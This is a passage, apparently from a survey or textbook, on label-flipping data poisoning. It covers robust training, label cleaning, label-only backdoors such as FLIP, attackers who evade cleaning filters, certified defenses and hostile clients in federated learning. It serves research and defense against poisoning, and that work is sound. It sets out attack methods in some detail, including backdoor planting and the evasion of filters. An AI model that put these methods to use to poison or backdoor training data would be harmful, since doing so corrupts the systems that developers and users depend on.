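A developer can also change how often the network sees each example. Some methods speed up training by favoring examples with large gradients, which is roughly the opposite of the small-loss rule. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, mislabeled the 25% of examples with the largest gradients. A method that favors large gradients then drew 83% of its training samples from those examples, and the resulting network did no better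 than guessing.

An alternative method first trains three networks briefly and ranks the examples from highest to lowest loss in each. A mislabeled example usually ranks near the top in all three, whereas a correctly labeled example near the boundary between two classes may rank high in one network and low in another. The main network then trains more often on examples whose ranks differ widely. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this improved accuracy by 2.6 to 9.6 points over ordinary training under uniform and large-gradient flips, but lowered it by 1.2 points on clean labels. The three extra networks added only 2% to 4% to the computation needed for training.

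DivideMix did about as well but took 4.8 times as long. This result is consistent with its failure under BadLabel, because the two attacks select different examples. The examples with the largest gradients are probably ones that networks already find hard, so flipping them is closer to nearest-first than to BadLabel. The ranking method also assumes that wrong labels have large losses in briefly trained networks. BadLabel's flips violate that assumption, and Horváth and colleagues limit their claims to cases where it holds. Their attacker must also choose his flips before the developer trains the three networks, so he cannot adapt the flips to them.

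Other robust methods change how training combines the gradients from different parts of the data. Instead of the average, the developer can take the median of each coordinate, or a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested both against flips optimized to attack plain averaging. The flips still lowered accuracy under both, and random flips did consistently less damage. The damage from the optimized flips came close to that of Little-is-Enough, which manipulates the gradients directly. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi attribute the result to the attack's restricted nature. An attacker who can only flip labels still sends gradients computed from real inputs, which may not be extreme enough for a median or trimmed mean to exclude.

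## Experiments on label cleaning under attack

Label cleaning is meant to find flipped labels before training, so that the developer can correct them or delete the examples, whereas noise-robust training leaves them in the training set and is meant to limit their influence. Cleaning requires other evidence about each example's true class, such as the labels of similar examples, a small set of trusted labels, or a model's predictions. Random flips rarely make this evidence misleading, but an attacker can choose flips that do.

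### Ways to find a flipped label

A developer can compare each label with those of the most similar training examples. If a newsletter is labeled "legitimate" but the ten messages most like it are all labeled "spam", its label is probably wrong.

A developer with a trusted validation set can remove one training example at a time, retrain, and check whether the validation error falls. Paudice and colleagues note that this scales poorly, since 50,000 examples would take 50,000 training runs. The method can also miss flips that work as a group. If an attacker flips the labels on 60 of 99 copies of a newsletter, removing one flipped copy still leaves most of the labels wrong, so the validation error doesn't change.

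Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. Removing one of n examples changes the validation loss by approximately

gᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ / n,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of that example's loss, g is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A strongly negative value suggests a harmful example. Suppose an attacker flips only the label at 3 in the six-point example, so that w falls from 0.43 to 0.21. By this method, removing the point should raise w to 0.39, whereas retraining without it gives 0.47. The estimate has the right direction but is too small, because it ignores how the removal changes H. Attackers can use the same mathematics. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, use it to decide where to place harmful training points.

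Confident learning needs no trusted labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the training set into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three, so an example's label doesn't affect the prediction for that example. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives the class across examples with that label. The method flags an example if its label differs from the most probable class among those that reach their thresholds.

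Suppose the thresholds are 90% for "spam" and 70% for "legitimate". A message labeled "legitimate" is flagged if its predicted probability of being spam is 95%, but not if it is 80%. A message labeled "spam" is flagged if its predicted probability of being legitimate is at least 70%. The separate thresholds compensate for a model that is more confident about one class than another.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the noise is class-conditional, each label is more likely on its own class than on any other, and the predictions fall on the correct side of the thresholds. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% random flips, it found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Deleting the flagged images removed about 4,200 correctly labeled images along with 8,600 mislabeled ones, but test accuracy still rose from 78.4% to 91.1%. With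 40% flips, it rose from 60.2% to 86.7%.

False alarms are also common in data without artificial flips. When people checked 500 flagged ImageNet photographs, they found a problem with 58%, including photographs that show several objects or whose classes overlap. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors flagged by confident learning on CIFAR-10 did not match well with those people recognize.

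Predicting each label with a model trained without it does not protect against coordinated flips. On the attacked mailing list, about 150 of the 200 flipped messages help train the model used to check the other 50. If the model learns the reversed rule from them, its predictions will match the flipped labels.

| Method | Trusted labels | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with neighbors | Useful for tuning | Features that place examples of the same class close together |
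| Retraining without each example | Required | One training run per example |
| Influence functions | Required | A loss with useful second derivatives |
| Confident learning | Not required | Accurate predictions and class-conditional noise |

None of these methods needs the flip rate in advance, but a developer who deletes a fixed number of the most suspicious examples has to guess how many labels were flipped.

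### Relabeling by nearest neighbors

Paudice and colleagues test a cleaning method that changes labels instead of deleting examples. For each training point, the method finds the k nearest other points, usually by straight-line distance, and identifies their most common label. If the share of neighbors with that label is at least a threshold η, the method assigns that label to the point. Otherwise the point keeps its own label. The developer can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

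The threshold η lies between 0.5 and 1. With two classes, at least half of a point's neighbors always share a label, so at η = 0.5 every point takes the majority label of its neighbors, apart from ties. A point's original label then affects only the labels its neighbors receive. At η = 1, the method changes a label only if all k neighbors disagree with it.

Paudice and colleagues tested label cleaning in the same experiments as their greedy attack, using 100 training points from each of the breast cancer, MNIST and Spambase datasets. They set η to 0.5 and chose the k that worked best on a validation set of another 100 points, whose labels the attacker could not change.

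Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error several times when no cleaning was used. With cleaning, the error was close to its value without an attack on the breast cancer and Spambase data, and very slightly higher than that value on MNIST. When there was no attack, cleaning raised the error slightly, probably because it changed some correct labels. Paudice and colleagues expect these changes to do little harm where the classes overlap, since the method should relabel a similar share of each class.

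However, the trusted validation set was as large as the training set. A developer with 100 trusted labels could train on them instead, and the paper doesn't compare cleaning with that option. The experiments also didn't test whether a small trusted set could protect a much larger training set, which would be a more useful result.

On the breast cancer data, a larger k worked better when there were many flips, while a smaller k gave slightly lower error when there were few or none. The threshold η mattered more than k. A high η left more flipped labels in place, while a low η protected better but gave slightly higher error when there was no attack. The best settings therefore depend on the flip rate, which the developer usually doesn't know. Trusted validation data can help choose k, but only if the data used for tuning include the flipped labels.

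### A lone flip and a cluster

Suppose 11 spam messages lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 20, 21, 22, 25, 34, 44 and 54. An attacker changes the labels at 1, 20, 21 and 22 to "legitimate". The developer cleans the labels with k = 3 and η = 0.6, so two matching neighbors out of three are enough to set a label.

| Position | Label before cleaning | Labels of the three nearest neighbors | Label after one pass |
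|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | legitimate | 3 spam | spam |
| 20, 21 and 22 | legitimate | 2 legitimate, 1 spam | legitimate |
| 25 | spam | 3 legitimate | legitimate |
| All others | spam | at least 2 spam | spam |

The method corrects the lone flip at 1. Each flip in the cluster has the other two as neighbors, so the method leaves all three uncorrected. They also surround the correctly labeled message at 25, so the method wrongly flips its label. The training set has four wrong labels both before and after cleaning.

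Repeating the procedure makes this worse. In the second pass, the message at 34 has two neighbors labeled "legitimate", at 22 and 25, so its label changes too. The labels of the messages at 44 and 54 change in the third pass, which leaves seven wrong labels. Raising η to 1 would stop the spread but would still change the label of the message at 25.

A larger k forces the attacker to use larger clusters. For an odd k, every flip in a tight cluster survives if the cluster has at least (k + 3)/2 flips. That is 3 flips for k = 3 and 12 for k = 21, both small compared with the 200 flips on the mailing list. But a very large k would also include neighbors from other groups of messages and change correct labels.

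### Attackers who expect cleaning

Paudice and colleagues expect an aggressive attacker to flip points far from the decision boundary. Such a point usually sits among others of its true class, so its wrong label stands out. The greedy attack in their tests did not account for cleaning. They leave attackers who avoid detection or coordinate their flips to future work.

An adaptive attacker can try to evade label cleaning by flipping whole clusters, or points near the boundary, where the neighbors' labels are already mixed. These flips may do less damage, though. Flips near the boundary harmed SVMs less than random ones did, and the attacker can flip clusters only where the developer happened to collect similar examples.

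An attacker who can add his own training points does not have this second problem. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that common cleaning methods assume harmful points lie far from clean ones, so an attacker can defeat them by placing his points close to one another. Koh and colleagues tested this tactic against five filters, which measured a point's distance from its class average, that same distance along the line between the two classes, its loss, its distance from the main directions of the data, and its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor. In each test, the developer used one filter to delete the most suspicious 5% of each class.

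The attacker added points equal to 3% of the training set, which raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter the developer used. The added points sat in a few tight groups, so each had close neighbors. Koh and colleagues prove that this grouping does not limit the attacker when the classifier is a two-class SVM and the filter is fixed and accepts a convex region for each class. He can use copies of just two points, one per class, to produce any classifier he could produce with many different points.

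To get past the loss filter, two of the three attacks begin with a "decoy", a bad classifier that the attacker wants training to produce. The attacker then adds only points that the decoy fits well. If training produces a classifier close to the decoy, those points have low losses and the filter keeps them. The small-loss rule fails in a similar way under BadLabel. But the loss filter became much more effective when the developer used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected.

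These results concern added points, whose inputs the attacker controls, so they don't show what flips alone can do. Two of the filters, one based on the main directions of the data and the other on neighbor distance, score points using only their inputs. Flipping a label doesn't change these scores, so the filters would be a poor defence against flips even if they worked against added points.

In one test closer to label flipping, Koh and colleagues adapted ALFA to take test emails, flip their labels and add them to the Enron training set. At a budget of 3%, with only the class-average filter in use, error rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for attacks that also chose the inputs. They conclude that control over labels alone gives an attacker relatively little power. Their evidence comes from only one dataset and one attack, and ALFA does not deliberately choose clusters.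 The attacker also added examples instead of corrupting existing ones, so all the original correct labels remained.

### Backdoors made only of labels

An attacker with a narrower goal can do much more with a small budget. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, show that flips can plant a backdoor even if no training image contains the trigger pattern. Their attack, FLIP, works in three steps:

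1. The attacker trains a network on images that do contain the trigger and have the label he wants, and saves its parameters at many points during training.
2. He adjusts the labels of the clean images, allowing fractional values, until a training step on them changes the saved network almost as a step on the triggered images would.
3. He flips the labels for which a wrong class now scores highest relative to the true one.

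In the main CIFAR-10 test, the trigger was a faint wave pattern meant to make the network classify trucks as deer. Flipping 1,000 of the 50,000 labels made a 32-layer network misclassify 99.4% of triggered trucks as deer, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two points. When Jha and colleagues picked the images at random instead, 1,000 flips gave a success rate of only 16.2%. Random selection needed 5,000 flips to reach 94.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images then fell to 83.0%.

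The attack was weaker against some other networks. VGG-19, a 19-layer network of a different design, misclassified 48.0% of triggered images after 1,000 flips. The attacker also needs access to much of the training data. With 1,000 flips, the attack succeeded on 15.7% of triggered trucks when the attacker had 20% of the data and on 85.5% when he had 60%.

### Which features to check the labels in

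A label-only backdoor leaves the images untouched, so a developer can look for it only by checking the labels against the images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tests how the choice of features affects that check, using FLIP with 1,500 flips. In the attack meant to turn dogs into cats, 1,416 of the flips fell on dogs, which is 3% of all labels but 28% of the dogs.

The study scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbors that have a different label. It evaluates the scores by AUROC, the probability that a flipped example scores higher than a correctly labeled one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the flipped labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. The first network had fit the flipped labels by learning to give the mislabeled dogs features similar to those of cats,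 so their neighbors had the same label.

The supervised features scored poorly because the network had fit the flipped labels. The same network trained on correct labels gave an AUROC of 0.995, so supervised features can be suitable, although a developer with correct labels would have nothing to clean.

The study then deleted suspicious images and retrained the network. The "class averages" method in the table compares an image with the average features of each class, computed after dropping the 20% of each class farthest from an initial average. This method, confident learning and the neighbor check all used DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images, 2,981 in the truck attack and 2,728 in the dog attack. SPECTRE, an earlier defence, looks for unusual examples in the features of the network trained on the flipped labels. It deleted 10,000 images.

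| Cleaning method | Triggered trucks classified as deer | Triggered dogs classified as cats | AUROC, dog attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% | – |
| SPECTRE | 1.0% | 51.3% | – |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% | 0.959 |
| Neighbor disagreement | 8.6% | 53.6% | 0.967 |
| Class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% | 0.951 |

In the dog attack, class averages had the lowest AUROC of the three scored methods but left the safest network, so AUROC alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a method. AUROC measures the whole ranking, whereas deletion affects only the most suspicious few percent, so a method can rank flips above most correct labels and still put too few of them at the very top.

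SPECTRE nearly removed the truck backdoor, but to catch 90% of the flips in that attack, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labeled images, compared with 69 for the method based on class averages. Deleting the images with the highest training loss would have removed 14,382 correctly labeled images to catch the same 90%. SPECTRE was designed to set the number of deletions from the number of flips, which a developer doesn't know. The study instead fixed the number at 20% of each class.

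The truck attack was easier to clean up because trucks and deer look so different. No truck in CIFAR-10 has mostly deer as neighbors, so every truck relabeled "deer" stands out. In contrast, 265 dogs have mostly cats as neighbors, so the attacker could relabel them as cats without detection by this test. In two further attacks, where the count of such images was 72 and 82, the backdoor still worked on about a quarter of triggered images after cleaning. The count may therefore show in advance whether cleaning can remove a backdoor completely, but the study tested only one pair of classes with a count of zero. The attacker can also hide more flips than the count suggests, because flipped images that are close together make each other's false labels look correct, as in the cluster example.

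### When the attacker knows the check

The study also tested an attacker who has the developer's scoring code and uses it to choose flips with low suspicion scores. In the dog attack, class averages, the best method in the table, found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade that method, while the neighbor check found 58.5% of them. The neighbor check was also harder to evade directly. At the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place only 5 flips that escaped it, compared with 579 that escaped class averages.

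However, switching to the neighbor check gave the retrained network little extra protection. When flips were chosen to evade class averages, the neighbor check caught 45.0% of them and class averages caught 28.4%. Yet after 5% of the data was deleted, the attack's success rate was 22.2% with the neighbor check and 24.2% with class averages, a difference that could be due to chance.

Evading the cleaning also weakened the attack. The original flips had fooled the network on 94.7% of triggered dogs. Cleaning lowered the success of the evasive flips by only four to five points, so even without it they would have succeeded on less than 30%. Most of the protection thus came from the limits that evasion placed on the attacker, rather than from the deletions. The attack might remain more effective if the attacker were less restricted.

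All of these results depend on DINOv2 already recognizing the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10 well. Nearest neighbors in its feature space identify the correct class 96.3% of the time. The study did not test data such as medical scans or satellite images, where DINOv2's features may not group examples by class. A neighbor check could then flag correct labels and miss flipped ones.

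## Certificates against label flips

The attackers who evaded label cleaning were able to because they knew how it worked. That knowledge doesn't help against a certificate if they flip at most r labels, because the certificate proves that a prediction stays the same under every such set of flips, including those chosen by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. A filter that calls every message legitimate, for example, would give the same answers after any number of flips. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and certifies against a given number of flips. When two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 50% for any number of flips, so a classifier with a lower figure does worse than one that ignores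 its input.

### Attacks on a single prediction

Most certificates assume an attacker who wants to change one prediction, such as how a filter classifies his own advertisement. He doesn't care about the overall error, so he can use all his allowed flips on the training labels that most affect that prediction.

The algorithm in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* finds which labels to flip by adding up the estimated effects of individual flips until the total is large enough to reverse the prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use a similar attack but recompute the estimates after each flip. They tested it on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs with 1,800 training images. For more than 99% of the test images, 23 flips or fewer were enough to make an undefended network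 misclassify the image.

Those 23 flips are 1.3% of the labels, but the attacker could choose a different set for each test image. The result therefore doesn't mean that one set of 23 flips would ruin the classifier.

An attack that succeeds with 23 flips proves that a prediction can withstand at most 22. A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of flips the prediction can withstand, and the true number lies between the two bounds.

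### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues build their certificates with randomized smoothing. Conceptually, this means making many copies of the training set, flipping each label in each copy with probability q, and training a classifier on every copy. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that most of these classifiers predict.

Suppose q is 10% and an attacker changes one label from "spam" to "legitimate". Before the attack, that label was "spam" in 90% of the copies, and afterwards it is "spam" in 10%. The other labels vary as before, so no particular copy becomes more than nine times as likely. If 1% of the classifiers voted against the winning answer before the attack, at most 9% do so afterwards. After two flips the limit is 81%, so the winning answer could lose its majority. A 99% vote therefore certifies the answer against one flip, and a 99.99% vote certifies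 it against three.

Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly use a simpler formula. If the winning answer has a share p of the vote, the prediction withstands

r = log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

flips, rounded down. With q = 10%, a 99% vote certifies no flips and a 99.99% vote certifies two. The formula is easy to compute but cautious. A tighter calculation, which gives the one and three flips above, certifies about twice as many flips in general but takes longer to prepare.

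More noise reduces the effect of each flip the attacker makes. With q = 40%, the formula certifies 19 flips when 99% of the vote goes to one label, but classifiers trained on such noisy labels rarely agree that strongly. The table shows this trade-off for MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images. It gives accuracy in percent when the attacker can choose new flips for each test image.

| Flips per test image | Undefended network, under attack | Certified, q = 30% | Certified, q = 45% |
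|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| 100 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 75.4 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 40.9 | 59.5 |

The certified figures hold against any attack, but those for the undefended network could fall under a better one. At 2,000 flips, however, the classifier with less noise certifies fewer correct answers than a classifier that always gives the same answer would.

### Why least squares needs no sampling

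Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, and a random sample of them would give a certificate that is only probably correct. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems by training with least squares. The score for a test input is then a sum Σ αᵢyᵢ over the training labels, and the weights αᵢ depend only on the inputs, which the attacker can't change. A developer can compute the weights once and use the Chernoff bound to calculate an upper limit on the chance that random flips push the sum to the wrong side of the classification threshold.

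The six-point example has only 64 possible labelings. If each label flips with probability 10%, w has a 1.8% chance of falling to zero or below. One flip by an attacker can raise this to at most 16%, so the smoothed classifier certifies every correct answer against one flip. Two flips, at −3 and 3, were enough to defeat ordinary least squares.

On Dogfish, the best results came from a noise rate of only q = 0.01%, at which about five in six copies of the training set contain no flips. Certifying 23 flips with the formula requires the share of opposing votes to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which is too small to establish by sampling. The Chernoff bound can establish this, although Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic to compute it.

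The smoothed classifier certified correct answers for 81.3% of the Dogfish test images against 23 label flips. The same number of flips defeated the undefended network on more than 99% of the images. With 100 flips, certified accuracy was 51.7%. The two classifiers used features from different pretrained networks, so smoothing may not account for the whole difference between them.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed at or above 50% for up to 175 label flips, or 0.35% of the labels. The paper's text gives the noise rate for this result as 12%, but its detailed figures fit 1.2%.

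All these classifiers are linear, so they need good features to begin with. If the developer learned the features from the flipped labels, the weights αᵢ would change with the labels and the proof would fail. The Dogfish features came from a network trained on other kinds of images, and the CIFAR-10 features came from the training images without their labels.

### One flip reaches one model

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) replace the random copies with a fixed division of the data. They sort the training inputs without using the labels, divide them into k groups, and train one model on the labels in each group. The models then vote. Each label belongs to only one group, so flipping it can change at most one vote.

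Suppose 100 models cast 70 votes for "spam", 20 for "newsletter" and 10 for "personal". Each flip can move one vote from "spam" to "newsletter", which narrows the gap by two. After 25 such flips, both classes have 45 votes. The certificate therefore covers 25 flips if ties go to "spam" and 24 otherwise.

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2 flips, so large certificates require many models, each trained on few labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

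| Models | Labels per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Each model can do this well with 50 labels because all the models share features learned from the 50,000 unlabeled images. When Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 networks without such features, their vote was right only 44.5% of the time.

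The median of 392 certified flips is more than twice the 175 from smoothing, and the accuracy without an attack is also higher. But 392 flips are less than 1% of the labels. With 1,000 models, the method can certify at most 500 flips, half the 1,000 used in the label-only backdoor attack of Jha and colleagues.

A much larger certificate is possible when the inputs alone nearly separate the classes. For the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi divided the images into two clusters without using labels, then used a majority vote over the training labels to decide which cluster was which digit. The classifier is right on 95.5% of test images, and an attacker can't change any of those answers with 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The labels choose between only two possible classifiers, which give opposite answers on every image, so the attacker has to overturn the majority of the whole training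 set. Even correct labels can't fix the errors on the other 4.5% of images, which fall in the wrong cluster.

Dividing the data works badly when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on sorting papers into seven classes in Cora-ML, a citation network of scientific papers. With the labels divided among 80 models, the vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues improve the models by having each one predict labels for more papers, based on the citation links and its own confident predictions. These predicted labels depend only on the labels in that model's group, so a flipped label still affects only one model.

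### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Smoothing and voting give certificates for specially built classifiers, and these certificates may understate how many flips a prediction withstands. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents LabelCert, which computes exact certificates for a single classifier. LabelCert relies on the equivalence between infinitely wide networks and kernel SVMs described earlier.

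LabelCert avoids retraining the SVM for every set of flips by encoding the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy, such as a weight of zero for points outside the margin and C for points inside it. An optimization program then searches over labels and weights together for the combination that moves the test input's score furthest toward the other class. If even this combination leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the labels it found are a successful attack.

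The search uses three binary variables per training label, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. LabelCert is therefore practical only for a few hundred labels.

ScaLabelCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, avoids the search by making C very small. A training point's score can't exceed C times the sum of its similarities to all the training points. If C is small enough that this product is at most 1 for every training point, no point can lie outside the margin, whatever the labels are, and training gives every point the maximum weight C. The score for a test input is then a sum of the training labels, each weighted in proportion to its point's similarity to that input.

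The effects of flips therefore add up, and the attacker can find the most damaging flips by sorting, as described earlier. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a total of 10. Flipping the first lowers the total to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. The certificate therefore covers one flip. This calculation is fast enough to run on all of CIFAR-10, where a single model had useful certified accuracy against up to 1,000 flips. A small C can reduce accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy stayed competitive in their CIFAR-10 tests.

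With high probability, the scores of real, finite-width networks differ from the SVM's by at most an amount proportional to (ln w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. Widening every layer from 1,000 units to a million reduces this limit only about 16-fold. The certificate is therefore an approximation for an ordinary network, and it is least reliable for predictions with scores near zero.

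### New flips for each input, or one set for all

Certified accuracy normally assumes the attacker can choose new flips for every test input. This assumption fits an attacker with a single target, but it overstates the damage to a whole test set, because the developer trains the classifier only once, with one set of flips.

The earlier example with ten training messages shows the difference. Three messages are copies of a newsletter, and the other seven are unrelated. With two flips, an attacker can change the filter's answer for any one message, so no prediction has a certificate for two flips. But no pair of flips can change more than three answers, those for the newsletter copies, so at least seven of the ten predictions stay the same under any one attack.

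Sabanayagam and colleagues compute both kinds of certificate. In one test, they trained networks on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labeled papers per class. When four of the 20 labels (20%) could be flipped, they could not certify any prediction individually. Yet for every network they plotted, any single set of four flips was guaranteed to leave more than 40% of the test predictions unchanged.

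In the same test, one flip could change about 14% of a standard graph network's predictions, and two flips could change 44%. Further flips had much less effect, and five could change no more predictions than four. Sabanayagam and colleagues saw similar plateaus in other datasets but don't know what causes them.

### Fewer models with more labels

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that a single flip can change a model's vote. This may be realistic for a model trained on 50 labels, but a model trained on 5,000 can often withstand many flips. EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed alongside ScaLabelCert, calculates how many flips it would take to switch each model to each class. It then finds the fewest flips that could change the overall vote.

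In the example with 70, 20 and 10 votes, an attacker has to change 26 votes if ties go to "spam". If each change takes three flips, the attacker needs 78 flips, and the certificate rises from 25 flips to 77.

With strongly regularized networks on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips using 10 models, about 26.5% more than the 173 it certified using 1,000. With weak regularization, however, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of models.

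Both medians are also well below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi certified with 1,000 models. The comparison even favors EnsembleCert, because its median covers only correctly classified test images, whereas Levine and Feizi's covers all test images. The experiment shows that dividing the data can waste the robustness of a strongly regularized model, but not that ten models give the largest certificates available.

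### Changed inputs and labels that are already wrong

A certificate for label flips no longer applies if the attacker changes even one training input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends smoothing to attackers who change training inputs, labels and the test input together. The developer trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to whatever the attacker might change. Rose and Oprea bound how far each kind of change can shift the distribution of the noisy data, then combine these bounds into one certificate. Several earlier certificates, including some for label flips alone, are special cases of theirs.

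Most published results assume that the training labels are correct when the developer computes the certificate. But a mail provider has to use the labels it received, some of which an attacker may already have flipped. The certificate is still useful if the attacker flipped no more labels than it covers, because restoring the true labels would then not change the prediction. However, the provider doesn't know how many labels the attacker flipped.

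Suppose the true labels would give 70 votes to "spam", 20 to "newsletter" and 10 to a third class, and that ties go to "spam". If an attacker moves 15 votes from "spam" to "newsletter", "spam" still wins by 55 to 35, but the provider's certificate covers only 10 flips, which is too few to rule out that the attack changed the answer. If the attacker moves 30 votes, "newsletter" wins by 50 to 40, and the provider's certificate correctly guarantees that four more flips can't change this wrong answer.

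## Simulations of label-flipping clients in federated learning

A mail provider that suspects an attack can inspect the labels it has received, but a server in federated learning cannot, because the training data stay with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. The server runs the training in rounds. Each round, it sends the current model to some of the clients. Each of these trains the model further on its own examples and returns the change in the weights, called an update. The server then averages the updates to get the next model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the bank WeBank as applications of federated learning.

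The server doesn't have the clients' labels, so it can't clean them and has to look for signs of flipping in the clients' updates. An attacker can flip only the labels its own clients hold, and can't search the whole training set for the most damaging ones to flip. Most simulated attackers relabel every example of one class.

### How flips become a biased update

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how flipping a label changes the gradients in the last layer of a network trained with cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss with respect to each class's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of the class and y is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. For example, if the network gives a photograph of a truck a 70% probability of "truck" and 20% of "car", the correct label produces gradients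 of −0.3 for "truck" and 0.2 for "car". If the label is flipped to "car", the gradients are 0.7 and −0.8. The flip adds 1 to the gradient for "truck" and subtracts 1 from the gradient for "car", whatever the network predicts.

If a share h of the clients is hostile and all updates have equal weight, the server's average is

honest average + h × (hostile average − honest average).

When 10% of clients are hostile, the averaged update contains a tenth of their bias each round. In the example, the average gradients become −0.2 and 0.1, so training still raises the score for "truck". If all clients hold similar data and take one small step per round, the result is the same as flipping 10% of the truck labels in one central training set.

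In real rounds, the share of hostile clients varies more because the server usually picks only some of the clients. If 5 of 50 clients are hostile and the server picks 5 at random, 58% of rounds contain no hostile client and 7% contain at least two. If the server instead picked 1,000 clients per round from a much larger pool that was also 10% hostile, the hostile share would rarely differ from 10% by more than two percentage points.

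### Fifty simulated clients

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated this case in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 clients, picked 5 clients per round for 200 rounds, and made 2% to 50% of the clients hostile. Each hostile client relabeled all its examples of a source class as a target class. Recall is the percentage of source-class test images that the network classifies correctly, and the table gives the loss in recall in percentage points.

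| Source and target | 4% hostile | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat (CIFAR-10) | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trouser to dress (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Shirt to T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 |

With 40% of clients hostile, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, but the network recognized no dogs. That loss of dog recognition is greater than expected from the arithmetic above, since 60% of the dog labels were still correct. It may have occurred because hostile clients formed a majority in about 31% of rounds, and because each client trained for a full pass over its data before the server averaged the models, which differs from averaging single gradients.

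Tolpegin and colleagues found no clear tendency for label flipping to do more damage between similar classes. Without an attack, their network mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, but relabeling airplanes as birds usually lowered recall more than relabeling dogs as cats. This is partly because recall for dogs started at about 69%, so it couldn't fall by the 73 points that recall for airplanes lost when 40% of clients were malicious. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that do assume similar classes are easier to confuse, and choose the target class by its closeness to the source class in the network's features.

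The damage depended heavily on when hostile clients took part. When they took part only in the first 74 rounds, the network recovered to about the same recall as without an attack, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds. When they joined at round 75, recall swung from round to round with the number of hostile clients picked. Final recall for coats, which the attacker relabeled as shirts, was 51.5% if the last round included a hostile client and 89.6% if it didn't. An attacker therefore gains by keeping his clients available late in training. But the swings are partly due to the small number of clients in each round, since each one supplies a fifth of the average.

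To detect the attack, Tolpegin and colleagues take the part of each update that feeds the source class's output and use principal component analysis (PCA) to project it onto the two directions in which the updates vary most. In their plots, hostile and honest updates form separate clusters, even when only one of the 50 clients is hostile. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it has to repeat this for every class. The plots combine updates from 190 rounds, and all the clients had similar data. The published procedure ends with a plot, so a person has to decide where one cluster stops.

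### Aggregation rules that discount outliers

The server can also replace the average with a rule that gives extreme updates less influence. For example, if four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight and a hostile client sends −3, the average is 0.16.

- The median and the trimmed mean, which here leaves out −3 and 1.1, both give 0.9.
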